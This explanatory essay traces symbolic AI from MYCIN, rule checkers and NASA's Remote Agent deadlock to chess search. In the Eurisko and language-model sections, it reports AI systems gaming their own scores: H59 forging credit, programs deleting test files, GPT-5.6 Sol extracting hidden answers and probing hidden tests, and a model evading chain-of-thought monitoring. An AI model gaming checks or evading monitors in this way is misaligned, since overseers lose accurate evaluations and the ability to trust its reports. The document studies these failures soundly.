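John McCarthy, who gave AI its name, once told MYCIN that a culture from a male patient came from amniotic fluid, the fluid that surrounds a fetus. MYCIN accepted this. Its builders had added a rule that male patients are not pregnant, to avoid silly questions, but apparently nothing that made amniotic fluid impossible in a man. A doctor would notice the error without such a rule. The standard complaint about expert systems is this *brittleness*. They can perform well within their encoded knowledge and fail badly just outside it, with no warning. Learned models have a similar problem under distribution shift, but in MYCIN the gap is knowledge that nobody wrote down.

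Filling such gaps was slow. MYCIN's developers called knowledge acquisition "the critical bottleneck" in building expert systems. Specialists rarely had their knowledge in the form of rules, so a *knowledge engineer* had to question them, write rules, test the rules on cases and go back to them with the mistakes. The group built editing tools to let specialists do this alone, but found that as a subject became more complex, specialists had less time to spend on it. They also considered having a program read journal articles but concluded that preparing the articles for it would take as much thought as writing the rules.

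The builders wanted each rule to be a separate piece of knowledge, but the cut-off at 0.2 made rules interact, and the interactions grew as rules were added. Two rules that each support *Streptococcus* at 0.1 combine to give 0.19, which is too low for MYCIN to consider it. A third rule at 0.1 raises the total to 0.27, so MYCIN does consider it. Whoever adds the third rule changes the effect of the other two without editing them. Some members of the team wrote rules independently, while others set each new factor by comparing it with existing ones, and they argued over which method was right. Eventually the team put one person in charge of keeping the knowledge base coherent.

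### When the evidence is not independent

Certainty factors were meant to avoid bad assumptions. Simple diagnostic programs of the time used Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for updating a belief on evidence, and assumed that symptoms were independent of one another once the disease was known. Heckerman (1985), in *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors*, showed that MYCIN's method also contained hidden independence assumptions.

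The argument uses the likelihood ratio, λ, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. For evidence that favours the hypothesis, the certainty factor is defined as CF = 1 − 1/λ. A factor of 0.5 means that the evidence is twice as probable if the hypothesis is true, and a factor of 0.9 means that it is ten times as probable. If two pieces of evidence are independent, both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, their ratios multiply. The combined ratio here is 2 × 10 = 20, which gives a factor of 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. MYCIN's formula gives the same answer, 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95. The formula therefore agrees with Bayes' theorem under those conditions, but Heckerman found that practical problems rarely meet them.

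Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* uses news of the Chernobyl disaster as an example. Radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands have died should raise belief a great deal if they are independent, but much less if all three repeat one source. If each report has a certainty factor of 0.5, the formula for combining them gives 0.875 in both cases. Enough weak evidence also brings the total close to certainty, so that thirteen rules at 0.3, for example, give 0.99.

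In a second example, the formula moves belief in the wrong direction. A ringing burglar alarm is strong evidence of a burglary, and a neighbour's call is evidence that the alarm is ringing. Earthquakes also set off the alarm. If the owner hears a radio report of an earthquake, the rules raise the chance that the alarm is ringing, and therefore the chance of a burglary. But the earthquake explains the alarm, which makes a burglary less likely. Adding a rule that earthquakes count against burglary doesn't solve this, because with no alarm an earthquake is no evidence either way. A correct set of rules would need a separate rule for every combination of observations.

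Shortliffe, who had developed certainty factors with Buchanan, later accepted much of this criticism. In *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, Heckerman and Shortliffe recommended belief networks, also called Bayesian networks, which Pearl popularised. A belief network can represent the fact that burglaries and earthquakes both cause alarms, and calculate from this how learning of one should change belief in the other.

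MYCIN's builders knew about the double counting. They had written overlapping rules so that one missing laboratory result would not ruin a diagnosis, and they tried to compensate for the double counting by grouping related evidence and adjusting the factors by hand. They also found that small changes in the factors made little difference. MYCIN had to produce only a rough list of organisms worth treating, which probably explains why it did so well in the evaluation despite its faulty arithmetic. The same errors would have mattered in a program that had to give a patient the exact probability of a disease.

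### Asking the program why

When MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could respond by typing WHY. In the example above, a doctor who typed WHY when asked about the spinal fluid would see rule 2. Typing WHY again would bring up rule 1, which needs the result of rule 2. Typing HOW would show which rules had established a fact or would later try to establish it. MYCIN produced these answers from a list of the rules it had invoked, so they recorded the reasoning behind its advice. A specialist who disagreed with a conclusion could trace it back to the rule responsible.

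The record showed that a conclusion followed from the rules, but was little help in judging the rules. MYCIN used the same form for a cause (streptomycin can cause deafness), a definition (all *E. coli* are gram-negative rods) and a coincidence (more left-handed patients than right-handed ones have caught *E. coli* at one hospital). Many rules also left out the steps between a sign and its meaning. The group discovered how much was missing when it built a teaching program, GUIDON, on MYCIN's rules. Students found the rules hard to understand and remember without the underlying medicine, although the group had assumed that rules good enough for diagnosis would be good enough for teaching.

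### Checking the rules automatically

Nobody can compare several hundred rules by eye, so the Stanford group wrote a program to help. Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, in *An Approach to Verifying Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based Expert System*, describe a checker for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised on treating cancer patients in experimental trials. It looks for four faults:

- **Conflict:** two rules apply in the same situation and give different results.
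- **Redundancy:** two rules apply in the same situation and give the same result.
- **Subsumption:** two rules give the same result, but one has extra conditions, so the other applies whenever it does.
- **Missing rules:** no rule covers a situation that needs a decision.

The checker collects all the rules that set one value, lists every combination of their conditions, and records which rules apply to each. Suwa and colleagues give the example of seven rules for the dose of one drug, cytoxan. One of them, rule 76, is a default that applies only if no ordinary rule does:

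| Do blood counts call for a lower dose? | First cycle of chemotherapy? | First cycle after significant radiation? | Result of the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Rule 80 sets the dose |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Rules 67 and 667 are redundant |
| No | Yes | No | Default rule sets the dose |
| Yes | Yes | No | Missing rule |
| No | No | Yes | Rule 82 sets the dose |
| Yes | No | Yes | Rules 69 and 600 conflict |
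| No | No | No | Default rule sets the dose |
| Yes | No | No | Missing rule |

This covers every case without running any patients through the system, which testing can't do. But the table doubles with each further yes-or-no condition, so 3 conditions give 8 rows and 20 give more than a million. The method also relies on ONCOCIN having no certainty factors. Each condition is definitely true or false, so a patient belongs in exactly one row, whereas in MYCIN several rows could each be partly true. Redundant rules are also a more serious problem in MYCIN, because they count the same evidence twice. In ONCOCIN they cause trouble only if someone later changes one rule and forgets the other.

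A person still has to decide which reports matter. A checker that requires a rule for every combination will report missing rules for pregnant men and alcoholic infants, examples from Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe's *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a later version of the paper. While they were building ONCOCIN, the checker found rules that the cancer specialist had overlooked. It also found conflicts and redundancies, usually because someone had assigned a rule to the wrong drug or treatment. After one absurd suggestion for a missing rule, the team realized it should have recorded several yes-or-no facts as values of a single variable. A later checker, CHECK, which Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues (1987) describe in *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness*, worked on a wide variety of knowledge bases and also charted which rules depended on which.

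None of these checks tests whether a rule is medically correct. In the row with the conflict, rule 69 lowers the dose because of the patient's blood counts and rule 600 does not. The checker can report that they disagree but not which is right. If nobody had written rule 69, that row would contain only rule 600, and the checker would report no problem, although patients who needed a lower dose because of their blood counts would not get one. A specialist might catch the mistake by reading rule 600, but not if the error came from the specialist's own knowledge. MYCIN's builders concluded that analysing the rules was not enough and that the best test was to run cases and examine the advice. Suwa and colleagues add that even hundreds of test cases can rarely guarantee that a knowledge base is free of errors.

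## Remote Agent: a spacecraft planner that was model-checked and still deadlocked

In 1997 computer scientists at NASA's Ames Research Center applied model checking, a more powerful kind of checking than ONCOCIN's tables of rules, to part of a program called Remote Agent and found five errors. The program was designed to run a spacecraft without detailed instructions from the ground. In May 1999 it took control of Deep Space 1, a probe that NASA had launched the previous October to test 12 new technologies. Remote Agent froze in less than 24 hours because of the same kind of error in another part of the program.

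Ground controllers normally send a spacecraft a long list of timed commands, but Remote Agent took goals instead. *Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) lists the two goals Remote Agent received on Deep Space 1: spend an hour a day working out the craft's orbit, and run the ion engine for at most 12 hours. Three components turned these goals into commands.

### What each component reasoned over

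The *planner and scheduler* represented each aspect of the spacecraft, such as the state of the camera or the direction the craft was facing, as a timeline with exactly one value at any moment. Its model also listed constraints between timelines. *The New Millennium Remote Agent* (Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues, 1998) gives the constraints for taking a picture: the camera must be healthy and ready, enough power must be available, and the craft must hold the right direction throughout. The planner began with an incomplete plan, found a flaw in it, such as a picture with no place on a timeline, and added a constraint to fix it. If the constraints then conflicted, it went back to its most recent choice and tried a different option. A plan with 156 entries took a search tree of 649 nodes. The planner left many start times as ranges so that small delays would not ruin the plan.

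The *executive* carried out the plan. It broke tasks such as "take navigation pictures" into individual commands, ran many tasks at once, and tried to maintain the conditions each task relied on. It was the most like ordinary software of the three components. Its programmers wrote it in LISP, mostly as procedures, using a special-purpose language designed by Ron Garret of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL).

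The diagnosis component, *Livingstone*, used a model of the hardware's possible states. A valve, for example, could be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. The model included the consequences of each state, such as no flow through a closed valve, and the probability of each failure. If the executive commanded a valve to open and a sensor reported no flow, the valve might have stuck, the electronics driving it might be off, or the sensor might be wrong. Livingstone searched for the most probable explanation that fitted all the readings, then for the least demanding commands that would restore the lost function. When the team simulated a sensor failure in flight, the software correctly identified the sensor as the fault, rather than the device it was measuring, according to JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999).

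Remote Agent was therefore symbolic AI combined with search. Its manager, Doug Bernard, said it could not learn, according to the journalist John McHale. Unlike MYCIN's builders, who wrote rules that led towards particular conclusions, Remote Agent's engineers described how the spacecraft worked and used general search procedures to derive the actions.

Spacecraft engineers repeatedly asked the designers how anyone could be sure that the software would work correctly. Muscettola and colleagues answered in part that engineers could read the models and check that they described the spacecraft accurately, without understanding the search. This argument is good for the planner and Livingstone but weaker for the executive, because much of the executive's behaviour came from procedures running at the same time.

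### Model checking the executive

Programs that do several things at once are hard to test because the computer switches between their *threads*, the separate sequences of instructions, at moments the programmer does not choose. Two threads of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and one test run tries one of them. A model checker tries them all, provided that the model has a finite number of states. (Engineers verify neural networks by other means.)

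*Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, by Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, describes how the Ames group used a model checker called SPIN. SPIN cannot read LISP, so the group rewrote about 3,000 lines of the executive as a 500-line model in SPIN's language. This took about 12 person-weeks, and the checking took about one more week.

The model covered the executive's lock table. A task that needed some condition, such as the camera being on, first locked that condition so that no other task could switch the camera off. A separate database recorded which conditions actually held. A background process, the *daemon*, compared the lock table with the database and intervened if a locked condition had failed.

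The group checked two properties. One was that a task releases all its locks before it ends, which they wrote as a test at the end of each task. The other was that if a locked condition fails, every task relying on it eventually stops. No single moment can show that something will never happen, so they wrote this property in temporal logic:

```
[] (property_broken -> <> tasks_informed)
```

The square brackets mean "at every moment" and the angle brackets mean "then or at some later moment". SPIN negates the formula and searches for a run of the model that satisfies the negation, here one in which a condition fails and the tasks are never notified. Because the model is finite, a run that continues forever must return to a state it has already visited, so SPIN only needs to look for a loop in which the tasks are never notified. If it finds one, it prints the steps that lead to it. If it covers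 every state without finding one, the property holds for the model.

SPIN explored between 3,000 and 200,000 states for different versions of the model, and took at most about 20 seconds. Of the five errors, one broke the first property, three broke the second, and one only made some code run twice. The error that broke the first property let the daemon interrupt a task just as the task was releasing a lock, so the task ended with the lock still in place. The programmers had protected the rest of the task against such an interruption, but not the release. The programmers told the group that they would probably not have found these errors otherwise.

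### The missed signal

One of the errors that broke the second property was in the daemon. The daemon slept until a signal told it that the database or the lock table had changed. A change could also happen while it was awake and busy, so each kind of event had a counter, and the daemon looked at the counters before going back to sleep. The error could occur as follows:

1. The daemon compares the lock table with the database and finds no problem.
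2. It looks at the event counters, finds that nothing has changed since its last look, and decides to sleep.
3. Before it falls asleep, the computer switches to another thread. A locked condition fails, the database counter goes up, and a signal goes out. Nothing is asleep waiting for the signal, so it has no effect.
4. The computer switches back to the daemon, which carries out its decision and goes to sleep.

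The daemon is now asleep even though a condition has failed, and it will stay asleep until something else changes. This is a *race condition*, an error that depends on the order in which threads run. The group recommended putting the code that checks the counters and decides whether to sleep in a *critical section*, a stretch of code that other threads cannot interrupt.

The same pattern had a worse effect in flight. Two threads of the executive were exchanging signals, and each needed a signal from the other to continue. One checked its counter, found no change, and went to sleep, missing a signal that had arrived just after the check. The other then waited for a reply that only the sleeping thread could send, which left both in a *deadlock*. A later event could have woken the daemon, but neither of these threads could wake the other.

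### Five days in May 1999

Remote Agent took control on Monday 17 May at 11:04 am Pacific time. It planned, took pictures of asteroids, and made a new plan when the team simulated a camera switch stuck in the "on" position. At about 7 am on Tuesday, the ground team realised that Remote Agent had not commanded the engine to stop. The spacecraft was otherwise healthy. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues recount in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the team used the executive's low-level commands to collect information, then ended the run. About 70 per cent of the test objectives were complete.

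Garret described the diagnosis in *LISP in Space*, a CoRecursive podcast interview. The engineers first asked for a list of every running process and what it was waiting for. One was waiting for something that should already have happened, which made the fault almost immediately obvious. By late Tuesday afternoon, the team had found the cause, a missing critical section. JPL's press release credited Remote Agent with supplying a list of possible causes, but according to the engineers, the software reported its state and people worked out the reason. They could do this within a day because they could trace each stalled process to a particular place in code that people had written.

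Overnight the team wrote and tested a correction, along with a new six-hour scenario to cover the remaining objectives. The mission's managers accepted the scenario but refused to send the correction, because it hadn't been tested enough and the error was unlikely to recur in six hours. In the months before the experiment, the team's own review board had likewise rejected 18 of 66 proposed changes, including 6 of the last 10, because every fix altered a program that had already been tested.

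The new scenario ran on Friday. Some supporting software failed to confirm that the engine had changed state, so Remote Agent correctly stopped the engine's start-up. SpaceDaily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space* explains that the objectives did not depend on this start-up because the engine had run earlier in the week. The team counted all the objectives as met.

Remote Agent qualified for flight through conventional testing, and NASA did not rely on model checking to protect the spacecraft. As a safeguard, a single command from the ground or from the spacecraft's own fault protection could shut Remote Agent down completely.

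### Why the checks and the tests missed it

The programmers wrote the faulty code after the 1997 check had ended, so it was never in the model. The Ames group had set out to evaluate the method. It was not assigned to check the whole executive and did not have the resources to do so.

Repeating the check on the new code would have helped, but the model would still have differed from the program. Havelund and colleagues had used their judgement to decide which details to leave out, without proving that the simplified model kept every error in the program, and they acknowledge that it may have lost some. Every error they found in the model was also in the LISP code, so there were no false alarms, but they could not tell from this how many errors they had missed.

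The event counter illustrates the difficulty. In the real program it can rise without limit, so the number of states is infinite. In a later model, the group made it count 0, 1, 2 and return to 0. But three events in a row then leave the counter where it started, so they can go undetected in the model for a reason that does not exist in the program. The group went on to build a tool that replaces the counters with true-or-false statements about them, such as whether two counts are equal. When the tool cannot determine whether a statement is true, the model allows both possibilities. The simplified program can therefore do everything the real one can and perhaps more, so it may produce false alarms but will not hide an error of the kind being checked.

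Garret suggests a different gap. He remembers a formal proof that programs written in his language could not deadlock, and says that a programmer who couldn't get the behaviour he needed called a lower-level LISP function instead. Havelund and colleagues report no such proof, only a check of two properties, both of which failed. Garret was speaking more than twenty years later, and he also remembers reviving the stuck run, whereas the team's report says the team ended it. But the bypass is plausible, because the faulty code contains the name `esl::event-count`, and LISP programmers normally use the double colon to reach parts of a package not meant for outside use. If he is right, the language's protection against deadlock depended on programmers following an unwritten, unenforced rule not to call lower-level functions.

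More than 300 hours of system-level testing had not exposed the deadlock either. JPL's release puts the number of runs on the ground at about 3,000, enough to give a 95 per cent chance of producing an error that occurs in one run in a thousand. That calculation assumes that the timing in space matched the timing on the ground. Havelund and colleagues point out that the order in which threads run is highly sensitive to the operating environment, so a long series of successful tests is weak evidence of how the software will behave on a computer in slightly different conditions.

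### Would a verified planner have helped?

The planner also had faults, though they did not cause the deadlock. In early 1999 the team found that it sometimes failed to produce a plan in the time allowed because its search kept backtracking. The testers had assumed that turning the spacecraft took at most 20 minutes, but it could take over an hour. Compressing a six-day scenario into two days had also removed the slack that made planning easy. The automatic tests covered every pair of settings, but one of the failures depended on three values at once. The testers used their knowledge of the model to pick out 25 times at which the shape of the plan would change, and ran 88 tests around them. These tests uncovered two more errors and showed that the planner would still find no plan at about 0.5 per cent of possible start times. The team prepared a procedure in case that happened.

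A separate program could check each finished plan against the constraints, which is much easier than proving that the search is correct. It would not guarantee that the planner finished in time, and it would accept a plan based on a wrong turning time if the model contained the same mistake. It also would not have prevented the deadlock, because the plan called for the engine to stop but the executive failed to send the command.

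NASA later tested other autonomous software, including the Autonomous Sciencecraft Experiment, which JPL's *Space Technology 6 Technology Validation Report* describes. But even a long record of success for verified planners would be evidence about planning, and little evidence about the threads that carry out the plan, unless someone had verified those too.

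## Eurisko: a symbolic program that gamed its own scoring

Remote Agent froze because of a timing error in ordinary code. Eurisko, another program built from readable symbols, failed in a way people now associate with machine learning. One of its rules got a nearly perfect score without doing anything useful. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, conceived Eurisko in 1976 and described it in *EURISKO* (1983). He wanted it to discover new concepts and new *heuristics*, rules of thumb that often help but aren't guaranteed to work.

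Eurisko grew out of AM, Lenat's earlier program, which started from set theory and searched for interesting mathematics by making small changes to short LISP programs. AM stalled as its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, because small changes to long programs seldom produced anything useful. It needed new heuristics for the new areas it reached but couldn't produce them.

### Heuristics that work on heuristics

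Eurisko stored each concept and each heuristic as a *unit*, a record with named *slots*. At first each heuristic had one IF slot and one THEN slot, which often held more than a page of LISP, and changing that code almost always produced a useless rule. Lenat then divided the code among dozens of narrower slots, such as a quick test of whether a rule might be relevant and a slower test of whether it was. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce usable rules.

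Units also had *worth* scores between 0 and 1,000. The unit for the energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had two. One measured the gun's value as a weapon, and fell from 500 to 100 after simulated battles showed that ships could carry enough armour to stop it. The other measured how useful the unit had been to Eurisko's own research, and fell from 500 to 400 after the program spent time comparing energy guns with other weapons and learned little.

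An *agenda* for each topic listed possible tasks, rated by the reasons for doing them. Eurisko took the top task, checked that the reasons still held, and ran the heuristics that applied. Because heuristics were units, a task could be about a heuristic. Lenat gives this sequence:

1. One heuristic recommended generalizing any operation that had often succeeded. A heuristic called H12 qualified, so Eurisko put the task of generalizing it on an agenda.
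2. Another heuristic noticed that H12's quick relevance test joined its conditions with AND, and made a copy that used OR.
3. The copy passed the quick test much more often, but it was never truly relevant any more often than H12. Eurisko deleted it.
4. Eurisko then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake. One said never to replace AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions. Eurisko followed each of them only some of the time while it kept records of how they did, and this one became permanent.

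### The rule that claimed credit

H59, one of the first heuristics Eurisko produced, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues examined it and could not see what made it so good. They watched it run and found that whenever Eurisko made a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

Lenat wanted a heuristic's worth score to reflect its contribution, but Eurisko judged that contribution partly from a record that heuristics could edit. Eurisko generated many rules and favoured those with high scores, so a rule like H59 that happened to raise its own score by editing the record would do well, without any intention to cheat.

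Fixing the problem was harder than deleting H59, because the heuristics had full access to Eurisko's code and could change any safeguard Lenat added. He finally put a small "meta-level" of code where the rest of the program could not modify it. This abandoned part of his original design, which let Eurisko rewrite even the code that controlled it, although its attempts to do so had always caused bugs. The protected code kept heuristics from forging credit, but it could not ensure that the credit they earned measured what Lenat cared about.

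Eurisko also found loopholes outside its own code. In 1981 and 1982 Lenat entered its designs in a national tournament for the war game Traveller, in which each player had a trillion credits to spend on a space fleet. Most players brought about 20 huge ships. Eurisko's first fleet won with 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and carrying many small weapons.

Some of the designs depended on oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, for example from 370 people to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Its fleet also included a tiny ship that enemies could not hit. A losing fleet could leave that ship in front, withdraw the others for repairs, and effectively start the battle again. The organizers banned such repairs the next year, and Eurisko won again with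 a different fleet.

Lenat called these discoveries loopholes and doubted that they had much to do with real naval design, but this did not bother him because he wanted to win the tournament. The organizers had expected more conventional fleets, so from their perspective the designs were specification gaming.

### What rests on Lenat's account

Lenat is the only source for the story of H59, though other people witnessed the tournament. His paper describes H59 in one paragraph, without the text of the rule or the code that stopped it. Lenat also influenced the scores by going through the night's results each morning, deleting heuristics he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He credited himself with about 60 per cent of the tournament win.

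For decades nobody else could inspect the program. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, a programmer known as White_Flame found the code in an archive of Stanford files (*Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*). Another programmer, seveno4, has published a version that runs on a revived form of the original LISP system (*EURISKO*). Neither reports reproducing H59.

AM had already drawn criticism on similar grounds. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used it as an example of AI research built on large, impressive programs whose theoretical content is unclear, and found its techniques "somewhat obscure". Lenat agreed with their general complaint and conceded that some of the rules he had listed separately were combined into single blocks of code in the program. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain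 its successes and failures.

Lenat himself returned to the question in the Eurisko paper. He concluded that AM's success looked like a fluke, because useful mathematical ideas happen to be short expressions in LISP, so small changes to LISP code often produced new ones. Haase (1987) noted in *Discovery Systems* that returning to an old program in this way was unusual in AI, where researchers normally left projects alone after a few good examples.

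These criticisms are a reason not to rely on the details of H59. But the mechanism is plausible, and researchers later documented similar failures in programs that worked quite differently.

### Evolution and a boat race

*Evolutionary search* makes random changes to a population of candidates, scores them, and builds the next generation from the highest-scoring ones. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), by Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, collects researchers' accounts of times this process surprised them. Three of the cases below come from that paper. The fourth comes from reinforcement learning. *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei wrote for OpenAI, describes a program they trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners.

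| Intended task | What the score measured | What the program found |
|---|---|---|
| Repair a faulty sorting program | Whether the numbers in the output were in order | Always return an empty list, which has nothing out of order |
| Write a program that produces a given output | How far the output differed from target files | Delete the target files, after which the test gave full marks |
| Win at five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board | Games won | Play so far away that opponents' programs ran out of memory and crashed |
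| Win a boat race | Points for hitting targets along the course | Circle in a lagoon, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared |

The boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it scored about 20 per cent more on average than human players.

Deleting the files is the closest match to H59, because in both cases the program interfered with the scoring itself. Write protection would have prevented the deletion, but not the empty list, which passed the test as written. To rule that out, the test also has to check that the output contains the same numbers as the input.

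### Language models, and a measurement that cheating spoiled

The same problem can make measurements of a model's capabilities unreliable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tests them on software tasks and estimates their *50% time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR published *Summary of METR's predeployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol*, about an OpenAI model. METR counted it as cheating if the model exploited a bug in the test environment or used a strategy that the task ruled out. It detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task Sol extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer. On another it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the hidden tests contained.

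The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves four honestly, cheats on three and fails three. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 57 per cent if the evaluator discards those attempts (four out of seven), and 70 per cent if cheating counts as success. The 50 per cent horizon is therefore below 16 hours on the first method and above it on the other two. METR's suite has few long tasks, and discarding the attempts in which Sol cheated left no data for several of the most informative ones.

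None of the three methods measures what METR wanted to know. Counting cheating as success gives credit for unsolved tasks, while counting it as failure may underrate a model that could have solved a task honestly but found a shortcut first. METR did not consider any of the figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

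Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, including one in which its staff score evaluations that models have designed. A model can't pass such a task by reading a hidden answer file. But human scoring is slow, and developers have made most of their recent progress by training models on coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* links this kind of training to reward hacking, since the training rewards whatever passes the check.

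### Does any optimizer do this?

A common explanation is that specification gaming follows from optimizing an imperfect measure, whatever the technique. Some simple arithmetic supports it. Suppose that one candidate in 1,000 exploits the score, and that an exploit always outscores an honest solution. A program that tries *n* independent candidates and keeps the best will choose an exploit with this probability:

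1 − 0.999ⁿ

That is 1 per cent for 10 candidates, 63 per cent for 1,000 and more than 99 per cent for 5,000. This holds whether the candidates are rules, programs or sets of weights. Searching through more candidates makes the problem worse, even though the measure stays the same.

The calculation also shows three conditions that the explanation leaves out: an exploit has to exist, the program has to be able to reach it, and it has to score higher than solving the task as intended. MENACE learned from a crude measure, but its boxes held beads only for empty squares, so it could never have won by crashing an opponent. MYCIN made mistakes, but it was not trying to raise a score, so its rules were not rewarded for being wrong. The failure therefore comes from optimization, which only some symbolic programs use. A search for a proof can go wrong in much the same way if someone has written down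 the wrong theorem.

The historical cases can't show how often this happens, because people collect them for being surprising and nobody counts the imperfect measures that caused no trouble. Recent tests of language models do give rates, which vary widely. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that Gray Swan, an AI security company, found reward hacking in 0.8 per cent of tests for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, across 25 scenarios. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 per cent in those tests but 11 per cent on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, so the figures also depend on the choice of tests. IT Brew reports that instructions such as "Do your own work" sometimes help.

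All of these models learned partly from rewards, but their rates differ more than an imperfect measure alone would explain. An imperfect measure makes it possible to game the score, but how often a model does so also depends on its training and instructions.

### What learning changes

Lenat estimated that each ship had 50 parameters with about ten possible values each, so Eurisko already had 10⁵⁰ possible designs to search for a single ship. The scarcity of candidates that worked held it back. When it designed electronic circuits, about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting. Lenat thought that if the rate had been one in a billion, the task would have been beyond the computers of the 1980s. Random changes to large programs mostly broke them.

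A language model can write long programs that usually run, so it can produce exploits that random changes almost never would. Sol's attack on the hidden tests required several pieces of working code that fitted the way METR's test system handled submissions. A Traveller fleet could exploit only the rules of the game, but a model that writes and runs code can try anything that its harness and the computer's permissions allow. Restricting those permissions is the modern counterpart of Lenat's protected code, and like that code, it does not correct a bad score.

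Learning also affects what people can find out afterwards. H59 was a readable rule. People had to watch it run to understand it, but then they knew exactly which rule was responsible. Anyone watching the boat could see it circling, but the network's weights contain no readable rule for staying in the lagoon. People can read the code a language model writes and often its *chain of thought*, the text it produces while working towards an answer. METR had access to Sol's chain of thought. These records can reveal a particular exploit, but not whether training has given the model a lasting goal of scoring well.

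The records may also become less reliable. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which TheZvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model was better than its predecessor at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Lenat could delete H59 and check that it was gone, but developers have to train a language model further to change such behaviour. METR warns that future models that show much less of it may have learned to avoid detection.

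## Chess and Go programs: from written evaluation to learned judgement

Board games mostly avoid the problem that spoiled Eurisko's credit system, because the rules leave little doubt about who has won. But a program can rarely search to the end of a game of chess or Go, so it has to judge unfinished positions, and those judgements can be wrong. People wrote the formulas that chess programs of the 1990s used to judge positions. Today's strongest chess and Go programs still search, but they use neural networks to judge positions. They are much stronger than their predecessors, but human players have learned to exploit a weakness in several of the Go programs.

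### Deep Blue and alpha-beta search

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. It ran on a 30-node supercomputer with 480 chips designed for chess and examined about 200 million positions a second.

Deep Blue used alpha-beta search, a version of minimax that keeps two numbers, both from White's point of view. *Alpha* is the highest score White can already guarantee, and *beta* is the lowest score Black can already hold White to. Once alpha reaches beta, one of the players has an option elsewhere that is at least as good, so the program can stop searching that position.

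Suppose White has two moves, Black has two replies to each, and White then moves again. The evaluation function gives these scores:

| White's move | Black's reply | Scores White can then reach |
|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | 3, 5 |
| A | A2 | 6, 9 |
| B | B1 | 2, 4 |
| B | B2 | 7, 1 |

The search goes through the table from the top:

1. After A and A1, White would choose 5. Black can therefore hold White to 5 if White plays A, so beta is 5.
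2. After A and A2, the first score is 6. White would get at least 6 here, so Black would prefer A1, and the search skips the 9.
3. Move A is worth 5, so alpha is now 5.
4. After B and B1, White can get only 4. Move B is therefore worth at most 4, and the search skips both scores under B2.

The program chooses A for White after looking at five of the eight scores. If the search had started with B, it would have needed six. The order matters much more in a large tree. With 35 legal moves in each position and a search eight moves deep (counting each player's moves separately), the full tree ends in about 2.25 trillion positions. Alpha-beta needs only about 3 million of them if it always tries the best move first. Chess programs therefore use rules of thumb to guess which moves to try first. A bad guess slows the search but doesn't change the answer.

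Deep Blue's chess knowledge was mostly in its evaluation function. The designers aimed to include every term they found in chess books and to add terms for the known weaknesses of computer players. They also left room for extra hardware in case new weaknesses appeared during play. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the usual form of such a function, using Stockfish, the champion program of 2016, as their example. People define features of a position, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, and each feature φ has a weight *w*:

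v(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s) + …

If an extra pawn has a weight of 1 and an open line to White's king has a weight of −0.4 (both numbers invented), a position with one of each scores 0.6. Anyone can see which terms produced the score, as with MYCIN's rules, but the weights may still be wrong.

### The horizon effect

A search that stops after a fixed number of moves can stop partway through an exchange of captures. Suppose a program looks only one move ahead and its queen can take a defended pawn. The program counts a gain of one pawn, but the opponent then takes the queen, which is worth about nine pawns, leaving the program eight pawns worse off.

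Chess programs reduce this problem with *quiescence search*, which continues past the normal limit until the position has no unresolved captures or checks. Silver and colleagues note that the raw evaluation is considered accurate only for these quiet positions.

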